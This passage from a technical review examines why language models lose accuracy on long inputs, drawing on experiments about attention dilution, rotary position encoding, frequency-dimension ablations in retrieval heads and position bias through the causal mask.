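Liu's competing statements assign codes to nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so some give the river a conflicting code. These conflicting statements account for most of the loss. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% with no conflicting code for the river and 25–52% with at least one. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.03 nats with no conflicting code, 1.37 with one and 2.24 with two. Extra statements about other nouns explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

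However, nothing in these texts marks 4821 as the right code. If a text gives the river two codes, even a perfect reader can only guess. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes on average, and a reader who guessed evenly among all the codes would lose about 3.9 nats, most of the 4.76 that Liu measured. The largest effect in the experiment therefore arises partly because the question has no single answer. Statements about other nouns, which leave the question answerable, were nearly harmless in short inputs. Liu couldn't measure their effect in longer ones, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a rival code.

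Attention on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of length explained only 2–8%. Most of these trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range in which length was unlikely to explain much. But the result was similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention explained 32% of the variation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%. Adding the number of rival codes to attention explained at most 4 percentage points more, as expected if rival codes increase loss by drawing attention away from the evidence.

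This is only a correlation, and the retrieval results come from one synthetic task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### Misleading passages at a fixed length

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used misleading passages that don't contradict the evidence. They searched Wikipedia for passages related to each question and removed any that contained the answer. They then varied the share of misleading passages while holding the input length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens. The rest of the filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated line about green grass and blue sky.

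Accuracy fell steeply as the share rose from zero to 10%, and only slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

The dilution formula predicts a curve of this shape. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence scored 7 to 10 above the repeated line but only 2 to 3 above the misleading passages. Suppose the text has 1,000 filler passages, each as long as the evidence, and the evidence scores 8 above the harmless ones and 2 above the misleading ones. If all the filler is harmless, the evidence gets 0.75 of the attention. Replacing ten harmless passages with misleading ones cuts this to 0.37, and replacing 100 cuts it to 0.07. Replacing the other 900 can lower it by at most another 0.07.

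A second experiment fits the formula less well. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, 20% in misleading passages and 80% in random ones. They removed only random passages until 47,000 tokens remained, which kept about 26,000 tokens of misleading text in place throughout. In another series, they started with 80% misleading passages and removed only those. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series. The type of passage removed made a difference only below 47,000 tokens, where the second series had almost no misleading passages left.

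If misleading passages take nearly all the attention that goes to filler, removing random passages should hardly have helped. Random passages may compete for attention more strongly than the repeated line for which Gao and colleagues measured the margins. Or a shorter input may help in some other way, such as by bringing the evidence closer to the question. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter context. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that length does not harm retrieval, at least when a text contains misleading passages.

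### Changing the attention itself

To show that lost attention causes errors, an experiment must change only the attention. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked the model's 672 attention heads by how much attention each gave that document while the model wrote its answer.

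In the top head, the relevant document received 0.29 of the attention when the model answered correctly and 0.11 when it answered incorrectly. The incorrect answers include only those to questions that the model got right when it saw that document alone, so they are long-context failures in the strict sense, though 20 documents is not a very long input.

They then changed the weights directly. If a head gave the relevant document a total weight of π, they replaced it with

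π′ = π^τ

and rescaled the other weights so that the total stayed at 1. An exponent τ of 0.1 turns a weight of 0.11 into 0.80. An exponent of 1,000 turns it into practically zero.

| Input | Attention in the top 20 heads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 documents | Unchanged | 0.59 |
| All 20 documents | Raised on the relevant one | 0.916 |
| All 20 documents | Lowered on the relevant one | 0.320 |
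| Relevant document only | Unchanged | 0.847 |
| The 19 irrelevant documents | Unchanged | 0.276 |

Lowering attention to the document reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the document. Raising attention in fewer than 20 random heads, with a milder exponent of 0.3, improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. So in this model, the amount of attention a small group of heads gives the evidence affects whether the answer is right.

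The gain from 0.59 to 0.916 overstates how much of the original failure was due to lost attention. With the intervention, the model did better than when it was given only the relevant document, so the intervention did more than undo the distraction. The researchers knew which document held the answer, and by raising its weight they in effect pointed the model to it.

Zhu and colleagues also trained small vectors to add to the heads' queries and keys. The vectors need no label when the model is in use, and they raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. The extra attention on the relevant document came mainly from the attention sink, while the irrelevant documents kept their share or gained slightly. Evidently the heads could attend more to the relevant document without attending less to the irrelevant ones.

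*DySCO* provides evidence from longer inputs. Its test task lists the links of a network and has the model follow a path through them. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the amount of attention on that link fell sharply. This is what dilution should look like, since the evidence keeps its place in the ranking while its share shrinks. (Every added link is also a possible competitor, so the task doesn't isolate length.)

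At each step, the method uses the retrieval heads' ranking to choose tokens and adds a constant to those tokens' scores in every head. On MRCR and another long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, this improved Qwen3-8B's results by up to 25% compared with YaRN alone, which adjusts RoPE so that a model can take longer inputs. Nobody supplied the answer's location, so the gain must come from better use of a signal the model already had.

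Sharpening all attention equally is less reliable. Multiplying every attention score by the same number above 1 widens the gaps between scores, which should favour the evidence if it has the highest score. But when Gao and colleagues multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.11, accuracy fell at every proportion of misleading passages they tested. They suggest that the rest of the model had adapted to the original attention during training.

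*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports the opposite for inputs longer than those used in training, where position-dependent sharpening substantially reduced the retrieval losses of ordinary attention. The paper also describes a sparse design that retrieved poorly even though its attention stayed about equally concentrated as inputs grew, so dilution can't explain every failure. At the million-token scale, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures to the spreading of softmax attention and tests modified versions of softmax as a remedy. At that length, filler can impair retrieval even with a margin of 14.

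### What length still costs in reasoning

Models may fail to find a code and fail to solve a problem for different reasons. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed whole maths word problems in the middle of 64,000 tokens of visible filler (60,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2). The filler was encyclopedia and news prose, other maths problems with worked solutions, or other maths problems without answers. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved.

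| Model | No filler | Neutral prose | Solved problems | Unanswered problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 58 | 0 | 4 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100 | 100 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96 | 72 | 56 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 76 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92 | 96 | 92 | 60 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but the main contrasts are much too large to be due to chance. Three of the models lost no accuracy when the filler was neutral prose. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of neutral prose but almost none placed in the middle of other maths problems. Across the tests with maths filler, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when the problem came at the end.

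Competing content explains much of the failure on long inputs, though it doesn't necessarily compete for attention. When the input contains other unanswered problems, a model may solve the wrong one. Length remains a possible explanation because of one exception, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about a third of its accuracy when the added text was prose unrelated to mathematics. Its accuracy stayed near 90% when the problem came after the prose, so the loss depended on position as well as length.

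Blank space is a worse control than prose. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of spaces reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by 1.6 points. Spaces carry no information, but a model rarely sees thousands of them in a row. Du and colleagues also used spaces as filler, placing all of it before the facts so that the facts were right next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. This rules out distance between the facts and the question as the only cause, but the unusual filler could still explain some of the loss. Larger models lost less, and GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points with up to 30,000 spaces.

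The best evidence that length still matters in reasoning comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. Each problem was complete and came at the end of the input, with no competing problems. The models identified the plays as irrelevant, but all five scored lower and produced shorter reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% and its reasoning from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% and reasoning from 24,200 tokens to 11,900. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas made little difference to the two models tested with them.

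Most of the missing reasoning was checking that came after the first candidate answer. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached that answer only slightly sooner with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, but then stopped much earlier. To test whether the added text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With no added text, the model finished reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. This rose to 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the difference came from the prompt.

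Dilution does not obviously explain this. In a separate test, a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and so little text should take hardly any attention from the problem. Rodionov and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so attention may still play some part.

Training accounts for some of the effect. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on problems that often included up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. After fine-tuning, the model's reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the input as without them. But the added text still lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning, so restoring the length of the reasoning recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

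## Is rotary position encoding to blame?

Filler usually moves the evidence farther from the question, and rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes attention scores depend on that distance. A model could therefore fail on a long input even if nothing in the filler competed with the evidence.

### An attention score as a sum of waves

A typical attention head has 128 numbers in each query and key. RoPE treats them as h = 64 pairs and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position p, it turns arrow n through an angle of pωₙ, where

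ωₙ = B^(−n/h), for n = 0, 1, …, h − 1

The base B is a constant that the developers choose. The query's arrow and the key's arrow turn at the same speed, so the angle between them changes only with the distance m between the two tokens. The score is

S(m) = Σₙ rₙ cos(mωₙ + φₙ)

The content of the two tokens sets the height rₙ and starting point φₙ of each wave, and the distance between them determines where on each wave the score is read.

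The waves differ greatly in speed. Wu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the example of "France" and "chair", calculate the number of turns for a base of 500,000 (as in Llama 3) and a text of 32,768 tokens. The fastest pair makes 5,215 full turns over the text, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Of the 64 pairs, 42 complete at least one turn at that base, and 60 would with Llama 2's base of 10,000.

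### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Suppose a head's query comes from "country" and the head has only two pairs that matter, one fast and one slow. Let D(m) be the score of "France" minus the score of "chair" when either word is m tokens away:

D(m) = cos(0.0001m) + 2 cos(m)

At distance 0, D is 3, so "France" scores higher than "chair". At distance 3, D is −0.98 and "chair" scores higher. At distance 6, "France" scores higher again. This is semantic reversal, in which distance alone changes which key scores higher. Wu and colleagues measure it as the share of distances from 0 to M − 1 at which D is negative, where M is the text length.

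In the example, "chair" wins about a third of the time at short distances, because the slow wave adds nearly 1 in favour of "France". By 15,708 tokens the slow wave has dropped to zero, and "chair" wins half of the time. Beyond that distance, the slow wave favours "chair".

Removing the fast wave would prevent the early reversals but make neighbouring positions hard to distinguish. Suppose a question asks for the item right after "Oslo" in a long list. A head that finds this item by its position has to score one position differently from the next. The slow wave changes by less than 0.0001 per token, so neighbouring positions would get practically the same weight. The fast wave changes by 0.67 between distances 3 and 4.

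Wu and colleagues call this fault positional insensitivity and define it through the change in score from one position to the next, relative to the size of the waves:

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / √(Σₙ rₙ²)

The head is insensitive at m if g(m) falls below a chosen threshold.

### What the proofs establish

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) showed that attention's preference for similar tokens over random ones decays with distance, and derived a minimum RoPE base for each context length.

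In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) hold a query and its keys fixed and treat the distance as random. As the text gets longer, more pairs of dimensions make many turns, and their waves add up to something like random noise with an average of zero. If one token scores higher than another at one distance, the chance that it scores lower at a different distance then approaches 0.5. The chance that a far position scores higher than a near one also approaches 0.5. They also prove that a score can stay the same when a token moves or when a different token replaces it.

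A larger base slows the rotations, which protects preferences between tokens but makes positions harder to tell apart. According to Du and colleagues, no base preserves both these preferences and the ability to tell positions apart.

The noise approximation assumes that no single pair of dimensions dominates the score, but in trained models one often does. When Wu and colleagues sampled comparisons between keys in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a single slowly rotating pair accounted for 92% of the total squared wave height. They therefore wrote a version of the theory that allows waves of any height.

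It depends on how much of the score comes from fast pairs, meaning those that turn often enough over the text to behave like noise. To keep some neighbouring positions distinguishable, the fast pairs' share of the wave height must satisfy

share ≥ (ζ − c/M) / R

where ζ is the required difference between neighbours and c and R are constants. The term c/M is the most that the slow pairs can contribute, and it shrinks as the text gets longer. The fast pairs then have to supply more of the difference, which raises the lower limit on how often preferences reverse. Beyond some length, the head can't keep both faults within the chosen tolerances for that comparison.

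The result holds under these conditions:

- The query and the two keys keep the same content at every length.
- Every pair in the head rotates, at the standard speeds given above.
- Across distances, D follows a bell curve closely enough for the estimate of reversals to stay within a set error.
- The lower limit on reversals is within the tolerance at the shortest length considered and above it at the longest.

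If the last condition fails, the theorem gives no maximum length. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a length at which the lower limit is certain to exceed a suitably small tolerance. With Qwen3-8B's base of 1,000,000 and the constants from their numerical check, that length is about 5 billion tokens. Those constants are deliberately cautious, so the conflict could start far earlier, but the proof doesn't show that it starts at the lengths people use today.

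### From one comparison to a whole model

The theorem and its formula for D cover only one head comparing two fixed keys, each placed in turn at the same distance. In a real text, 4821 and 7130 are at different distances, and thousands of other keys compete with them. Their vectors also depend on the surrounding text, and after the first layer they can carry position information from the causal mask.

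A model can also split the two jobs between heads. One head can use slow pairs to find "Oslo" from far away, and another can use fast pairs to read the next item. The theorem rules out only a single head that does both jobs with the same comparison.

Training may not find such an arrangement, or the arrangement may not be reliable enough. Du and colleagues report that having many heads and layers was not sufficient to overcome the limits in their experiments, but this doesn't follow from the proof about a single score.

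Errors in counting positions are weak evidence for or against rotary position encoding as the cause of long-context failures. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet. Long distance can't explain that error, so a similar error at 100,000 tokens may have nothing to do with distance either.

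### RoPE Profiler

To connect the theory to actual tasks, Wu and colleagues built RoPE Profiler, which reuses queries and keys saved during an ordinary benchmark run:

1. Sample up to four tokens from the question and 16 from the context, and take their queries and keys in a fixed 5% of the heads.
2. Keep these vectors fixed and calculate their scores at every distance up to the length of the input.
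3. Compute a Semantic Score (one minus the estimated share of reversals) and a Positional Score (the average of g).
4. Rank all tasks on both scores. A task with a worse semantic rank than positional rank counts as more susceptible to reversal.

They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. Reasoning tasks tended to be more susceptible to reversal, while finding one item among many keys tended to be more susceptible to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.658 but differed sharply for finding the item before or after a target in a list. The three versions of this task took the top three places for reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

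The ranks are relative, so some task has to come last on each score even if neither fault ever causes an error. The profiler samples tokens without regard to which are evidence, and it doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones. It uses the preference at distance zero as its reference, whether or not that preference would help with the task. Because the calculation uses each input's length, the models may agree partly because they were given the same texts.

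### Do the interventions confirm the diagnosis?

Wu and colleagues then changed the fast pairs in the selected heads. For tasks that the profiler had classed as more susceptible to reversal, they stopped the fast pairs from rotating or reduced their contribution to the score. For the other tasks, they increased that contribution. If none of the settings helped, they tried again with 10% of the heads. The best setting improved performance on 31 of the 49 tasks in Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and on 32 in Llama, by up to 25.

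These are the best results of a search, measured on the same examples that the researchers used to choose between settings. If three independent settings each had a one-in-three chance of beating the original score by luck, at least one would beat it on about 70% of tasks. The settings here aren't independent, because they change the same heads in similar ways, but some of the gains probably come from choosing the highest-scoring setting. Wu and colleagues call the search exploratory and say that choosing a setting for real use would require new examples.

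The table gives some of Qwen's results from the first round, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Examples | Original | Rotation stopped | Fast part removed | Fast part halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting objects, 16,000 tokens | 25 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Deducing from rules, 3,000 tokens | 25 | 72 | 88 | 88 | 76 |
| Questions on several documents, basic | 100 | 78 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
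| Questions on several documents, easy | 100 | 76 | 66 | 70 | 77 |
| Item before or after a target, 3,000 tokens | 12 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33 |

The 20-point gain is a rise from one correct answer to six. All three settings helped on that task, so the gain may well be real. But on the two tasks with 100 examples, five of the six results were worse than the original.

The last row is the strongest evidence against the diagnosis. The profiler ranked this task as one of the most susceptible to reversal, yet suppressing the fast pairs halved the score in two of the three settings. Scores on longer versions of the task also fell. Both results would be expected if the task depends on telling neighbouring positions apart, so the theory seems to have predicted the effect better than the profiler did here.

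The gains show that changing the balance between fast and slow pairs can improve answers, but not that semantic reversal caused the original errors. The search tried only the direction that the profiler recommended. Confirming the diagnosis would require showing that the opposite change doesn't help on the same tasks, and repeating the test with other heads.

### Switching off frequencies inside retrieval heads

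Removing some of the pairs is another way to find out what they do. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) starts by observing that when a head has to attend to a token at an unknown distance, a fast pair can be at almost any angle. No query and key can make that pair reliably raise the right token's score, so the head should learn to ignore it during training.

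They first tested this in a very small model that learned to look up values by their keys. With RoPE, the model gave little weight to the fast dimensions, and removing them barely affected its predictions. Without RoPE, it showed no such pattern.

They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They masked 32 of the 128 dimensions in heads that attend strongly to the documents. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three positions of the relevant document.

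| Model | Nothing masked | 32 fastest | 32 slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Masking only the 16 fastest dimensions raised accuracy in all three models by 0.2 to 2.6 points. This matters for the theory of semantic reversal. If noise from the fastest pairs in these heads caused many of the errors, removing it should have corrected many answers, but it corrected few, at least with 20 documents. Perhaps training had already left those pairs with little influence in these heads.

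Chiang and Yogatama conclude that the slow dimensions matter most over long distances. In Llama, masking the 16 slowest dimensions cut accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but accuracy didn't fall when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. In Qwen, however, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

These experiments did not test randomly chosen dimensions or other heads as controls, so disabling any quarter of a head, or slow dimensions anywhere in the model, might have caused the same damage. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) added both controls. The test hid a random five-character passphrase in about 4,000 tokens of text from books. Bayram identified retrieval heads by checking whether they attend to the passphrase when the model answers, and zeroed dimensions in the top 30 heads at once. OLMo-2-7B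 found every passphrase before the intervention.

| Dimensions zeroed in each head, out of 128 | Slowest: accuracy | Random: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect on accuracy, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in an equal number of other heads from the same layers. OLMo's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 2.17 to 2.19, so the damage was largely limited to retrieval.

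In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in 30 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 31%. The same change in other heads reduced it to 92%, and perplexity rose by 10%. The slow dimensions therefore matter for more than retrieval in this model.

Intervening on only some heads can miss the effect. When Bayram changed 31% of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads, accuracy fell by half a point, but changing all of them lowered it by 69 points. Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. The unchanged heads were presumably enough to find the passphrase.

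A control also failed in Mistral. In one run, zeroing the slow dimensions in half of the supposed retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 14 points, while doing the same in the control heads reduced it to zero. Bayram then selected heads by a stricter measure of copying. With those heads, the intervention reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, and the controls had no effect. Bayram concludes that the first method had picked the wrong heads. This is plausible, but Bayram adopted the stricter measure after the control had failed, and the result comes from a single run.

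### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that long-range retrieval depends on the slow dimensions and hardly at all on the fast ones. Bayram's controls make this result much stronger than it was in 2025, though the tests are simpler than Chiang and Yogatama's questions about documents.

The studies disagree about whether large query weights indicate an important dimension. Chiang and Yogatama treat them as a rough sign that a model uses a dimension. But when Bayram zeroed the 16 dimensions with the largest weights in OLMo, accuracy stayed at 100%. Retrieval heads had smaller weights than other heads in Qwen and larger ones in OLMo, with no significant difference in two Llama models. The size of the weights is therefore a poor guide to which dimensions matter for retrieval.

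Bayram also tested whether a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42, and Llama 3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The two models differ in much more than their base, so this shows only that a large base doesn't rule out retrieval heads.

Like the ablations of whole retrieval heads, these experiments show what success depends on, not why an intact model fails.

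### Rotation or content?

Zeroing a dimension removes both the effect of its rotation and any information the head stored there. Bayram suggests that the slow dimensions matter because they encode position over long distances. They could instead matter because they rotate so little that a head can use them to match content, almost as if RoPE weren't applied.

An experiment by Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, supports the second explanation. They found that several models concentrate much of their query and key strength in a narrow band of frequencies. When they stopped the rotation of all dimensions slower than this band but left their content in place, performance hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the damage from zeroing slow dimensions, but the two results fit together if the models need the content of those dimensions and not their rotation. (The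 comparison isn't exact, since zeroing the slowest dimensions may also remove part of the band itself.)

The dominant pair in Qwen3-8B turns by only 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens, so query and key arrows that line up perfectly at distance zero still have 86% of their effect at that distance. Over 131,072 tokens, the pair would turn by 124 degrees, and the same match would lower the token's attention score. Developers usually avoid this by slowing the rotations when they extend a model's context. But as *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* explains, slower rotations also make nearby positions harder to distinguish.

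Training affects which pairs a model relies on. According to Oka and colleagues, the position of the band depends on the base and the length of the training texts. The band forms early in training and remains after developers extend the context. A model could therefore fail on long inputs because it learned to rely on pairs that rotate slowly enough for its original training texts but not for longer ones. In that case, neither RoPE nor the training data alone would fully explain the failure.

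RoPE can also cause failures by disrupting the attention sink. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) found that queries and keys normally form two tight, separate clusters, which lets the first token act as a sink that receives most of the attention. On inputs longer than those in training, the rotations spread the clusters until they overlap, and the sink stops working. This can't explain errors on inputs within the trained length.

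A direct test of RoPE would start with a long input on which the model fails and change only the rotation. Stopping the fast pairs in Qwen was close to this test, but it changed the selected heads' attention scores for every token. The masked-filler experiments changed the distance but also left a gap in the positions. In the river example, a cleaner test would give the key for 4821 the rotation it would have 200 tokens from the question, and leave its content and all the filler unchanged. If the model then answered 4821 instead of 7130, and similar changes to random filler tokens did not have this effect, distance would have been a cause of the error.

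## Why does it matter where in the context the evidence sits?

Moving the evidence changes its distance from the question and how much text comes before and after it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the answer document came first or last and lowest in between, forming a U-shaped curve when plotted against position.

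Vicuna-7B, an open model from the same year, has a U-shaped accuracy curve. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, gave it 20 documents with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. It answered 62.8%, 53.3%, 52.2%, 51.3% and 63.5% of the questions correctly, respectively.

### How strong the dip is now

Later studies disagreed about whether other models have this dip, perhaps because they used inputs of very different lengths. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with short sets of facts placed at the start, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of a model's context window. In all six, the dip was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the window. When the input filled more of the window, accuracy on facts at the start fell to or below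 accuracy on facts in the middle, and the models did better the closer the facts were to the end.

Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about one of the facts it depended on. When a model got the simpler question right, the evidence's position made little difference to its reasoning. The bias therefore seems to affect mainly how well models find evidence.

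More recent models vary a lot in how much the position of the evidence affects them. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku showed a marked U-shaped curve, with accuracy on inference questions falling to nearly 50% in the middle. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at exactly the halfway point, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed largely stable. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested fact-checking with up to 16,000 tokens. Models generally did better with evidence at either end, but position affected Qwen3 less than Llama.

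Some models now favour only the end. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B used evidence best in the last tenth of the input and made little use of it in early or middle positions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes the end as usually stronger than the beginning in large models reading natural text. The pattern also depends on the task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested instructions at five positions in a file and found no detectable U-shaped effect, though the study could have missed a small one.

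The best current models probably don't lose much accuracy on items in the middle of the context. GPT-6 Astra's high score on MRCR would be hard to reach if the model often missed them. Any explanation of the U-shaped accuracy curve therefore has to allow for models that don't show it, nearly all of which use a causal mask.

### Routes through the causal mask

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage of evidence at the start of the context by counting the routes that information can take through the layers. In a four-token text with one attention layer, the fourth token reads every token directly, so each token has one route to the fourth position. In a second layer, the vectors it reads already contain information from earlier tokens. The first token can now reach the fourth position by four routes, one through each position,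 while the fourth token still has only one. With three layers, the first to fourth tokens have 10, 6, 3 and 1 routes respectively.

Some routes contribute more than others. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each token then contributes to the vector at the fourth position after three layers. In the last column, each new vector is half attention output and half the old vector, which the residual connection carries forward.

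| Token | Routes by attention | Share, attention only | Share with residual connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Second | 6 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Third | 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

In a network built from attention alone, the start of the context has most of the influence and the end has almost none. Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens weaken this effect, but adding layers strengthens it again.

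Real models do use their most recent tokens. The theory didn't account for this because it left out residual connections, which let the last token keep its own vector without passing through attention. In the example, adding them is enough to produce a U-shaped curve.

### Is an untrained model already biased?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the same calculation for long texts. If x is a token's position as a share of the text, its influence after H layers of even attention is

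ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

where 1 would be an equal share. In a 24-layer network without residual connections, a token halfway through the text would have an influence of about 10⁻²⁶. Residual connections raise this enormously, because information can skip most of the layers, but the middle still gets less than the start or the very last token.

To check this, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how strongly the output at the last position responded to a small change in each of 2,048 input tokens. The result closely matched the theory (rank correlation 0.99) and was nearly identical without RoPE. Random queries and keys point in random directions, so RoPE's rotations make no difference on average. RoPE may still matter in a trained model, where the directions aren't random.

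The untrained curve also differs from the accuracy curve because its rise at the end is only one token wide. In a real prompt that token belongs to the question or the instructions (in the river example it is the final "is"), so the rise can't explain why models do well when the last document holds the answer. In the trained Qwen2, the rise covered roughly the last 10–15% of the text, so training had widened it.

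Training also increased the ratio between the influence of the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that ordinary training can't overcome the architecture's effect. But Vakilian and colleagues found that recent text is usually the most useful for predicting the next word, so spreading influence more evenly may have done little to improve the model's predictions. Chowdhury doesn't claim that this kind of influence measures retrieval accuracy.

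The formula also doesn't explain why the advantage of being at the start of the text disappears as the context window fills up, as Veseli and colleagues found. It depends only on a token's relative position, so the curve should look the same whether the text fills a tenth of the window or all of it. Something other than the number of routes must be changing, and RoPE and the lengths of the training texts are both possible causes.

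Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply similar reasoning to trained models. Attention rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, but they use weights measured in each layer instead. They score each predicted influence curve by how far, on average, influence would have to move to match the measured curve, as a share of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance was 0.60 with equal weights and 0.09 with measured ones. Most of the texts had only 256 tokens, but the measured weights also gave the closest match at 2,048.

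They then tested the theory by intervention. It predicts that weakening the output of every attention layer will move influence from the start of the text towards the end, and that strengthening it will do the opposite. They multiplied these outputs by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and measured the influence of the first 26 and the last 26 positions. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero and the changes were generally smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B, weakening attention lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21.

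The balance between attention and residual connections affects which positions influence the output. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between that influence and a model's accuracy to future work.

### Correcting the attention weights

*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh et al., 2024) treats the attention a document gets as the sum of two parts, one for its content and one for its position. Hsieh and colleagues measure the positional part by putting a meaningless dummy document in the same place and recording how much attention it gets. Suppose a relevant document in the middle gets 0.03 and a dummy there gets 0.01, while an irrelevant document at the start gets 0.06 and a dummy there gets 0.05. After subtracting the dummy's attention, the relevant document scores 0.02 and the irrelevant one 0.01.

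Chowdhury recounts that this correction significantly improved the use of evidence in the middle of the context. This improvement supports the idea that position affects accuracy through attention. But it can't show where the positional part of attention comes from, because the causal mask, the position encoding and any learned habits all affect the dummy document at once.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) used a cruder correction that also worked. It increased attention to the 5th to 25th passages in three sizes of Qwen3, and accuracy in the middle rose above accuracy at the ends. Increasing attention to every passage mostly helped at the ends and could make the dip in the middle slightly worse, because it does little to raise attention to the middle passages relative to the rest. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and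 moves the most important documents to the positions that receive the most attention, which improved results in ten models.

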